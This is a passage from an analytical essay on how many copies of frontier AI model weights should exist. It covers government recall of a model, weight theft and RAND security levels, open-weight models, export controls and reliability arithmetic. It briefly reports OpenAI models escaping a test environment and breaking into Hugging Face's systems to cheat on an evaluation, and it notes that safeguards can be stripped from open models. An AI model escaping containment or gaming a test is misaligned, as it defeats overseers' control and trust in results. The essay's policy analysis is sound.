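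The order therefore disabled all the commercial copies together. Additional American clouds would have stopped for the same reasons.

This was encouraging evidence that recall can work, because one developer and its hosts withdrew a frontier model from public use within hours even though several companies were selling it. AWS probably did not have to delete anything. Bedrock was serving the model again within a day of the controls ending, which suggests that the files had stayed in place or that AWS could reload them easily. The recall worked because every known holder cooperated, so it provides no evidence about how to stop someone from using a stolen copy.

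Most users could keep working because other models stayed available, which made an older model in the same cloud a much better backup than the same model in another cloud. The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, which was already Fable 5's fallback. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasts Fable 5's continuing suspension with Microsoft's announcement on 29 June that Claude in Foundry was generally available.

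The timing also helped, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have come to depend on it. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals had used for a year, they would have had to test their procedures again with an older one. The Glasswing partners had a harder time, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

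If an American agency had its own copy of Mythos 5 on a classified network open only to American citizens, it could have kept using the model lawfully because it would have had no foreign users to exclude. There is no public evidence that any agency had such a copy, but the example shows that continued lawful use depended on whether a holder could prove who its users were.

### Could a copy in Sweden have stayed on?

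At launch, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Regions can forward requests to other regions, so the Stockholm listing does not prove that the weights were in Sweden. When Classmethod checked on 1 July, AWS listed the model in Ireland, Tokyo and three American regions, but no longer in Stockholm.

Suppose the weights were on a server outside Stockholm on the evening of 12 June. The server would have been under Swedish law, and no Swedish authority had objected to Fable 5. But Amazon, which controls the server, is an American company. Almost all users of that copy would have been foreign nationals, whom the directive was meant to exclude. To keep serving its Swedish customers, Amazon would have had to defy its own government, and nothing suggests that Swedish law required it to. An EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions,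 but it covers only listed measures, mostly concerning Cuba and Iran.

A copy held by an independent Swedish company would have had a better chance of staying available. US officials could not have switched it off, and Anthropic could only have asked the company to shut it down. But American export rules still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. A company that ignored them might lose its supply of Nvidia chips and would surely never receive another Claude model. It might accept those losses in a war or a complete break with the United States, but probably not to avoid eighteen days without Fable 5.

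It would also have to replace the classifiers and monitoring that do not come with the weights. Without them, it would be offering something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Swedish regulators might themselves have wanted the model switched off.

The Swedish government could in theory seize the server and order local staff to keep the model running. It would have to move fast, because Amazon staff in Seattle could delete the weights or withhold a decryption key within minutes. A government that wanted this protection would need to arrange for its own machines, keys and engineers long before a crisis, and either get permission from the US government or be willing to act without it.

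### Approving customers before release

While Fable 5 was suspended, the US government took a milder approach with OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

A staged release does not disrupt hospitals or other users, because they have not yet built procedures around the new model. It also gives officials time to look for flaws before millions of people can exploit them. But Anthropic's experience is a reason not to expect too much from early testing. The company had worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the order still came three days after release.

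The power to approve customers is also considerable, because a government can use it to favour its friends when deciding which companies get the best model. A company that was never approved can't complain of losing a service it never had. Extra copies of the weights don't help such a company, since Microsoft could have GPT-5.6 running in a dozen data centres and still be unable to sell it to a customer officials had not approved.

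The administration's general plan for such cases began with the executive order of 2 June. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is covered. According to Mondaq, the government could review a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

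Critics on the left and right think the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that favours technology, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6. The paper argues that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved the review scheme involuntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Developers now have a strong reason to volunteer for review, because they know that declining may lead to an export-control letter.

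Just Security, a journal of national security law, argues that to impose a licensing system lawfully, the president would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress. It expects that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without either. That may be right about an open licensing rule, but informal pressure is harder to challenge in court. OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic settled its dispute through negotiation, so neither case produced a licensing requirement that a judge could strike down.

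The government reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. On 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not give an allied government a spare copy of a covered model without breaking its agreement with the US government.

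### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also takes back or disables what customers already have.

The Commission can first open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and leave the model on sale. A provider that refuses a request can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them against Fable 5 in June.

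This is closer to what Anthropic asked for on 12 June, when it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. However, this approach is slower. If a jailbreak really did let amateurs attack power stations, a long dialogue would be the wrong response, and nobody yet knows how fast the Commission would act in an emergency.

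A European order would also apply only to the European market, so Amazon could close Fable 5 to customers in Stockholm and Dublin and continue to serve it from Virginia to customers in Ohio. Copies outside Europe would then preserve the service for customers elsewhere, but not for Europeans. A hospital in Stockholm could lose access to an American model through an order from either Washington or Brussels.

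## Copies beyond control: theft and published weights

The US government's June 2026 order stopped every commercial copy of Fable 5 because Anthropic knew who held them and each holder cooperated. A thief would not cooperate, and Anthropic might not know the thief had a copy. A model with published weights is just as hard to recall.

### What each new site adds

Suppose a developer sends its model to a cloud company's data centre near Frankfurt. Engineers log in to the machines, technicians replace broken parts, and contractors maintain the cooling. The chips, network equipment and software come from dozens of suppliers, whose own employees can make mistakes or take bribes. The developer now has to trust all these people, none of whom it hired.

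A second data centre run by the same company usually adds less risk than a first one run by a new company, because the same security team and software protect both of the company's sites. A flaw in that software would still expose both. How much each new site raises the chance of theft depends on how many weaknesses it shares with the others.

RAND (2024) points out that most uses of a model don't require reading the whole weights file, so a holder can put the file behind an interface that allows use but resists copying. RAND also expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice. That helps only if someone reacts quickly, since a fast connection can move a file the size of Kimi K3 in about twenty minutes. A classified network with no link to the internet is harder to reach from outside, but a commercial service can't isolate itself this way because its customers need it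 online.

### RAND's security levels, and where developers stand

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, including national security officials and security staff from frontier developers. The study identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and sets out five security levels, according to a summary by co-author Dan Lahav's company.

Each level describes the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professional criminals looking for easy targets. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should withstand those hackers even when the model is one of their top priorities.

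A thief can target the least secure holder, so a developer at SL4 gains little from its own defences if one of its hosts is at SL2. Adding holders therefore makes sense only if the developer can check their security and refuse those whose security is too weak.

Outsiders can't easily make that check for existing holders. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's estimate of developers' levels, because the companies don't state them publicly. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, updated in July 2026, describes a policy of safeguards "proportional to the identified risks", but doesn't specify what kind of attacker those safeguards would stop. The month-long delay to a training run that Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus is more informative, because a company satisfied with its protection against theft would probably not have accepted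 such a delay to improve it.

No commercial holder can be assumed to have reached SL5, the top security level. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would take much more investment than developers seemed likely to make. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, so engineers were still working out what SL5 requires of a data centre.

### Are a cloud company's employees insiders?

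In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. The argument that followed is the most detailed public discussion of what trusting a host with a frontier model involves.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, then required the company's more dangerous models to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's term and is separate from RAND's SL3.) The standard required strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams". It did not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

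Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have such an espionage team. He thought that if a senior executive approved the theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude and could extract the weights without much difficulty. He objected that Anthropic's policy promised protection the company did not seem able to provide, though he did not think it was reckless to accept the risk.

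Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. He later told Habryka that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said that this kind of attack was outside the policy. He counted people with authorised access as insiders even if another company employed them. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He thought people who could only log in to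 the same machines would find the weights difficult to steal.

They also disagreed about motive. Karnofsky did not believe that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, unless AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed, and said it was a guess, that there was about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

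Habryka has the better case on the wording, since Karnofsky conceded that he did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" when he had understood it to mean access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky is more persuasive on the danger at the time, because Amazon and Google would have been stealing from a company they partly owned, and discovery would have frightened their other cloud customers. But neither side published evidence about the controls on the machines. Anthropic's staff can't enter the Bedrock accounts that hold the model, so Anthropic must rely largely on what AWS tells it about AWS's own employees.

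Both men were discussing a theft for commercial gain. A government could press a host's executives or engineers to hand over a copy, and the threat of prosecution might sway people whom money would not. The same standard excluded "state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic had made no promise about that case. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the dispute over definitions is now partly historical. A holder still needs to monitor the people with access to the machines, whatever the policy calls them, and could limit what any one of them can do by requiring several people to approve access to the decryption key.

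### Why a theft can't be undone

A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If the police later find the copy and delete it, they can't be sure that the thief didn't make another. The developer can change its passwords and repair the flaw that let the thief in, but the stolen model will keep working.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND named only two things a thief would still need: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

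The thief also avoids the safeguards outside the weights, such as the filtering and monitoring that CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes. The refusals trained into the weights are also weak protection, because removing them often takes very little computing power (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

Two early leaks came through people who had received a model legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already copied the files many times, and amateur developers built on the leaked models. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND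 cites these leaks as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their weights to people outside the company, and in each case one outsider was able to leak them without a break-in. A cloud company that runs Claude has far stronger controls than a research group with a download link, so the rate of leaks in 2023 is a poor guide to the risk at Bedrock. But the leaks do show why a developer should include a holder's employees among the people who could lose the weights.

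A stolen copy does not include the knowledge needed to build the next model. A later RAND report describes that knowledge as spread across code, documents, communications and people's heads. A thief's advantage therefore shrinks as newer models come out, unless the thief can keep stealing them.

In the discussion of Habryka's post, one commenter suggested that poor security might be useful, because developers would race less eagerly if rivals could steal their models, and a government that feared a secret model could steal it to check how dangerous it was. This takes the argument for independent holders to an extreme. Theft does spread a model more widely, but it gives copies to whoever is best at stealing, who may not want to restrain anyone. It also wouldn't give users continuity, because a state that had stolen Claude would not offer it to hospitals if Anthropic failed.

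### Published weights when the developer fails

Publishing weights distributes them as widely as possible. Anyone with enough storage can hold a copy, and the developer soon no longer knows how many holders there are. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

Publishing a model's weights protects continuity after a developer's collapse better than any arrangement with a few chosen hosts. If Moonshot AI closed, people running Kimi K3 on their own machines could continue without a bankruptcy court's permission, and those without machines could pay someone else to run it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that published models can be hosted by large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or by specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and that competition among hosts pushes prices towards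 the cost of computing. A hospital could switch hosts and keep the same model.

A company with its own copy could also keep the same version until it chose to change. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the example of a company that has tested a model on hundreds of internal cases. If the provider of a closed model updates it, the company may have to repeat those tests.

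The licence still matters. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and sell it. Kimi K3's licence is stricter and requires large cloud companies to sign a separate agreement. If Moonshot AI went bankrupt, a large cloud company that hadn't signed one would have to negotiate with whoever took over Moonshot AI's assets. Individual users would keep their copies, but the companies best able to serve millions of people might hesitate to offer the model.

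Published weights also remain available if a government orders only their developer to withdraw them. The Chinese government could order Moonshot AI to withdraw K3, and the company could take down its own service and download page, but hosts in California could keep serving the model. The US government could forbid American companies to serve K3, and most would obey, but the weights would remain on thousands of hard drives that no official could find.

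Closed models can also fail a customer by refusing a legitimate task. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading published models, had this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company tried to investigate with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it said took hours instead of the usual days. A second host running the same closed model with the same safeguards would probably have blocked the requests too.

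The drawback is that nobody can recall a published model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warn that users can also bypass its built-in safeguards. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in K3, Moonshot AI can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and a criminal would prefer the old one. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards someone had removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This doesn't show that its instructions would work in a laboratory, but no provider could have noticed the question.

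Wide distribution also does not correct a fault in the weights themselves, because every host that runs them reproduces it. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open models, cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

### How far published models trail closed ones

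Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best published models were about four months behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading published models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind in May, and found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier.

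These figures vary, as expected, because they measure different skills and models. Most predate Kimi K3, which may have narrowed the gap. But they compare published models only with closed models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a stronger model that it has not released.

If a developer collapsed, its customers could switch to a published model roughly as good as the one they were using about six months earlier, which weakens the case for spare copies of closed models. They would have to adapt their prompts and repeat their tests, which could take a hospital months, but for much other work the loss would be tolerable. Spare copies are most useful to customers who can't switch quickly or who need the best model, such as security teams looking for flaws before attackers do.

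The same gap limits the harm from theft, because a stolen model loses much of its special value once anyone can download an equally capable one. The dangerous period is the months before that. If Mythos 5 leaked soon after its release, attackers would have it while the Glasswing partners were still repairing the flaws it had found. If governments stopped the publication of strong models, a stolen copy would stay valuable for longer.

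### The dispute of summer 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese developers of stealing American technology through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had carried out the largest such campaign against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table", and a White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale.

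A developer can acquire some of Claude's abilities by distilling its answers, without stealing the weights. Stronger security at Amazon's data centres would not prevent this. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Uren quotes Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, as doubting that distillation could explain the model's performance. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that Fable 5, the supposed source, had not been available long enough to explain it.

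On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and more than 20 other companies published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They also defended distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. OpenAI and Google added their signatures within days.

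Anthropic did not sign, but replied that it opposed a ban on open models. Masnick is unconvinced, and argues that the restrictions Anthropic does support would remove everything that makes such models good. He is a harsh critic of the company, and a company can oppose a ban while still wanting limits on the most dangerous models. But Anthropic sells only closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business.

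The signatories have interests too. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points out that offering more models on Azure gives customers less reason to leave, and that cheaper models spare Microsoft the cost of using OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nvidia sells chips to companies that host models. The signatories' claim that customers gain independence may still be true, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it, but the letter is advocacy rather than a neutral assessment of the risks.

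The campaign had some success in August, when the US government left open models out of its new risk review. One common argument for this exclusion is that tests reveal little, because criminals will use a version without safeguards. Tech Policy Press replies that people can also strip safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, and that nobody regards this as a reason not to test closed models. Testers can also examine a version with its safeguards removed, as Anthropic has allowed for its own models. Testing an open model before publication is more useful than testing it afterwards, because nobody can recall it once it is published.

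The Manhattan Institute proposed a compromise in October. Developers want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, they would get it in exchange for publishing capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Customers would then have an American model to fall back on if a developer failed, though probably not that developer's best.

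### Where export controls can still work

No export rule can take back a file that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only if they restrict something a user still needs after obtaining the weights. For a large service, the most important of these things is chips.

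The attack on Hugging Face involved at least 17,000 recorded actions. A criminal running Kimi K3 on the single Apple computer that takes 1.87 seconds per token would need about five weeks for a similar attack, even if each action took only a hundred tokens. The victim would probably notice before then. With a data centre full of chips, the attacker could finish in hours. Chip controls therefore hinder large automated attacks more than they hinder someone who wants one careful answer.

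Governments could also try to control published models through the companies that host them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated the use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently said remote access to cloud software was not an export. If the department applied its new view to published models, it might order American hosts to shut out foreigners. Those customers could move to hosts in other countries, so the order would do little unless those countries imposed similar restrictions. It would also hurt ordinary businesses most, because they depend on hosts, while a determined attacker can run a downloaded copy.

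The administration has also threatened to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. This might slow Moonshot AI's next model by cutting the company off from suppliers, but every existing copy of K3 would still work. Just Security describes the whole chokepoint strategy as designed for "a world that no longer exists". That seems too sweeping for chips, which can't be downloaded as weights can.

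Governments have more power before weights are published, but the US rule of January 2025 deliberately did not use it. The rule exempted published weights however much computing had gone into them, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the Commerce Department thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. A licensing rule for publication might also conflict with the First Amendment, because American courts have treated computer code as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech too, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

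China faces no such obstacle. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including some AI models, to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering at once, even though the list was still a draft. It was not yet clear whether putting weights on a public website would count as an export. If it does, Beijing could stop the supply of new open models, which much of the world relies on. Companies would still have K3 and GLM-5.2, but these would gradually become outdated.

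### Nvidia, Hugging Face and the return of concentration

Thousands of people can hold published weights and still depend on a few companies. Most get the weights from one website, run them on one manufacturer's chips and rent those chips from a handful of cloud companies. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees China's free models as part of a deliberate strategy in which companies give away the weights and sell everything around them.

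In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). The leading maker of AI chips would own the main library of models that run on them. Nvidia has good reason to keep its promise, since free models increase demand for its chips. But it could still favour models tuned for its own hardware, and it is an American company that needs the US government's permission to export.

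If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove every Chinese model, existing users would lose nothing immediately, and copies would soon appear on other sites. But new users would have to decide which copies to trust. Hugging Face's page helps people find the genuine file, and if it were gone, a criminal could take advantage by offering an altered K3 under the same name. An intruder who altered the file on Hugging Face itself could reach far more people, and the July 2026 break-in showed that its systems can be breached.

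This dependence is much easier to escape than dependence on a closed model's host. A hospital that relies on K3 can store the file on an ordinary hard drive, along with a digital fingerprint obtained from Moonshot AI while the company still exists. It can also arrange in advance for two unrelated hosts to run that file. A Claude customer would need Anthropic's permission to do either.

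## What one more copy changes: a calculation

A spare copy makes customers less likely to lose a model and thieves more likely to obtain it. The calculation below shows why these two effects grow at different rates as copies are added. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, so the results mainly show which assumptions matter.

### Continuity needs one survivor, secrecy needs them all

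Suppose that n holders each have a working copy of the same model, and consider the next five years. Each copy has a probability q of failing for reasons of its own, perhaps because a host closes its AI business, and a failed copy stays down. A common cause, such as a government order, has a probability c of disabling every copy at once. Customers lose the model if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and all n copies fail separately. The probability of losing service is therefore

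c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Thieves succeed at each site with probability s, independently of the other sites. All n sites hold out with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 10 per cent, c is 5 per cent and s is 2 per cent. The probability that two copies both fail separately is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, so the probability that customers lose service is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95 per cent.

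| Copies | Loss of service | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.50% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 5.10% | 5.88% |
| 4 | 5.01% | 7.76% |

A second copy cuts the risk of losing service by more than half, but a third cuts it by less than one percentage point. Each new site adds nearly two percentage points to the risk of theft.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes "weakest link" systems, whose reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. Secrecy depends on the weakest link because one careless holder can leak the weights. Continuity needs only one reliable holder. Recall, like secrecy, depends on every holder. If each of the three independently had a 98 per cent chance of obeying a request to stop, the chance that all three would obey is about 94 per cent.

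### When another copy is worth its risk

Let L be the cost of losing service and T the cost of a theft. The second copy lowers the probability of a loss by 8.55 percentage points and raises the probability of a theft by 1.96 points. It is worth having if 0.0196T is less than 0.0855L, so a theft must cost less than about 4.4 times as much as a loss of service. The third copy lowers the first probability by only 0.855 points and raises the second by 1.92, so it pays only if a theft costs less than about 0.45 times as much as a loss. In general, going from n copies to n + 1 pays if

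T/L < (1 − c)(1 − q)qⁿ / [s(1 − s)ⁿ].

Each further copy multiplies the right-hand side by q/(1 − s), about 0.10 here, so the break-even point falls roughly tenfold.

For a model that mostly sorts letters and drafts reports, a second copy could easily pass this test. For Mythos 5, a theft might do far more than 4.4 times as much harm as an interruption, because criminals could use the model to break into power stations. L also falls if customers can switch to a published model that is only a few months behind.

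The people who want a spare copy may not be the ones harmed if a copy is stolen. A hospital would be harmed by losing Claude, but a stolen model could harm people anywhere. If the choice were left to the hospital, it would ask for more copies than the public should want.

The result depends heavily on the new holder's security. If the second holder had a 0.2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen, instead of 2 per cent, its copy would be worth making even if a theft did up to 44 times as much harm as a loss of service. At 10 per cent, the limit would fall to about 0.9 times. The case for a third copy is weak partly because the first two are fairly reliable. If every copy had a 30 per cent chance of failing, the limit for a third would be about 3.1 times.

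### Why independence matters more than number

*The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, by the reliability engineer Andrew O'Connor, describes how all three engines failed on Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 from Miami to the Bahamas. Each engine had lost oil because it was missing the same kind of seal. A fourth engine missing that seal would have failed too.

Much of the theory of common cause failures comes from nuclear power. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. A shared cause can make it far more likely that every part fails at once. Ten independent parts that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together once in a hundred billion billion trials. If one in a hundred of each part's failures had a cause that struck all ten, they would fail together about once in ten thousand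 trials.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Harry Jones, NASA Ames Research Center, 2025) explains that redundancy cannot reduce the risk of total failure below the probability of the common cause. The next table keeps q at 10 per cent and varies c.

| Probability of the common cause | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 10.90% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
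| 5% | 14.50% | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| 20% | 28.00% | 20.80% | 20.08% |

With two copies and a 5 per cent chance that a common cause destroys every copy, adding a third would reduce the risk of losing them all from 5.95 to 5.10 per cent. Keeping two copies and reducing the chance of a common cause to 1 per cent would lower that risk to 1.99 per cent, without creating a third place from which the weights could be stolen.

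Jones writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, but in the worked case they account for about a third of one copy's failures. If one copy still had a 14.5 per cent chance of failing, but only a tenth of that came from a common cause, a second copy would reduce the chance of losing service to about 3.2 per cent, and a third would reduce it to 1.7 per cent. O'Connor cites studies in which common causes contributed between 20 and 80 per cent of the time that reactor safety systems were unavailable. These higher figures can be consistent with Jones's tenth, because backups prevent most other failures from stopping the whole system. In the example above, the common cause would account for 46 per cent of losses with two copies and 86 per cent with three.

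The formulas do not account for the extra risk of theft that comes with independence. A second Amazon data centre probably adds less than the full 2 per cent to that risk, but it is no help if Amazon withdraws the model. A holder with its own engineers, software and government would be much more useful in a crisis, but it would also have its own weaknesses, which a thief who had failed at Amazon could try to exploit.

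### How independent Claude's holders are

Claude's holders can fail quite independently of one another in ordinary breakdowns. Neural Inverse, a small company that sells programming tools, reported in *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026) that Anthropic's own API failed on 2 June 2026 while Claude on Amazon's Bedrock kept working. The company sent its traffic through Bedrock instead. In late August Anthropic (2026) put its API's availability over the previous 90 days at 99.46 per cent, which means nearly twelve hours of downtime. If a second host were equally reliable and fully independent, a customer able to use either would have lost less than four minutes.

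A backup that works in one kind of failure may be useless in another. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, the backup customers needed was another Claude model on the same service. That backup might not have helped on 24 August, when errors affected Claude models including Fable 5 and Opus 5 for nearly three hours.

These outages lasted hours, and Anthropic was there to repair them. If a developer fails, the holders' independence depends on what they have in common.

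*Jurisdiction.* An American order belongs almost entirely in c, as the Fable 5 suspension showed.

*The developer's consent.* AWS withdrew Fable 5 when Anthropic asked, so anyone who can give instructions in Anthropic's name, including a new owner or a coerced executive, may be able to stop every host. This risk could also be a large part of c, though it should be smaller for OpenAI's models because Microsoft has its own licence.

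Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if it collapsed, but this is probably a smaller part of c unless the whole industry crashes.

Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, according to its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. A defect in one kind would not necessarily stop Claude everywhere. This roughly follows Jones's advice to use different technologies and manufacturers. He also advises against shared control, a standard that Claude's hosts meet less well.

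Jones, in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, distinguishes single external events that disable running systems together from defects that make systems fail in the same way, perhaps at different times. Spares kept offline avoid the first kind of failure but not the second. An unused copy of Claude on a disconnected drive would survive a cyberattack on every live server, but it would still have any flaws the running copies had, and a legal order forbidding anyone to use the model would still apply to it.

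### Identical copies make identical mistakes

The calculation so far treats a copy as either working or not, but a model can run perfectly and still give bad answers. If Claude overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because of something it learned in training, Amazon's copy will tend to overlook it too. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently, but one copy may also give different answers if a doctor asks it twice.

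Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), summarising this research, states that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own recruiters' first choice would usually still be available. Under fairly mild assumptions, at some levels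 of accuracy each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The theorem is about firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't apply directly to a hospital with a spare copy of Claude. But it shows that a second, independent judgement can be valuable even from a less accurate source, and a second copy of the same model can't provide an independent judgement.

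Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that it shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when every decision comes from one algorithm. The same should hold for copies of Claude, because a flaw that testers find in Amazon's copy is also in Google's, and one corrected model can replace both.

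Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that monoculture wastes information, because several different algorithms can correct one another's errors. They say one company could combine many algorithms into a single better one, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

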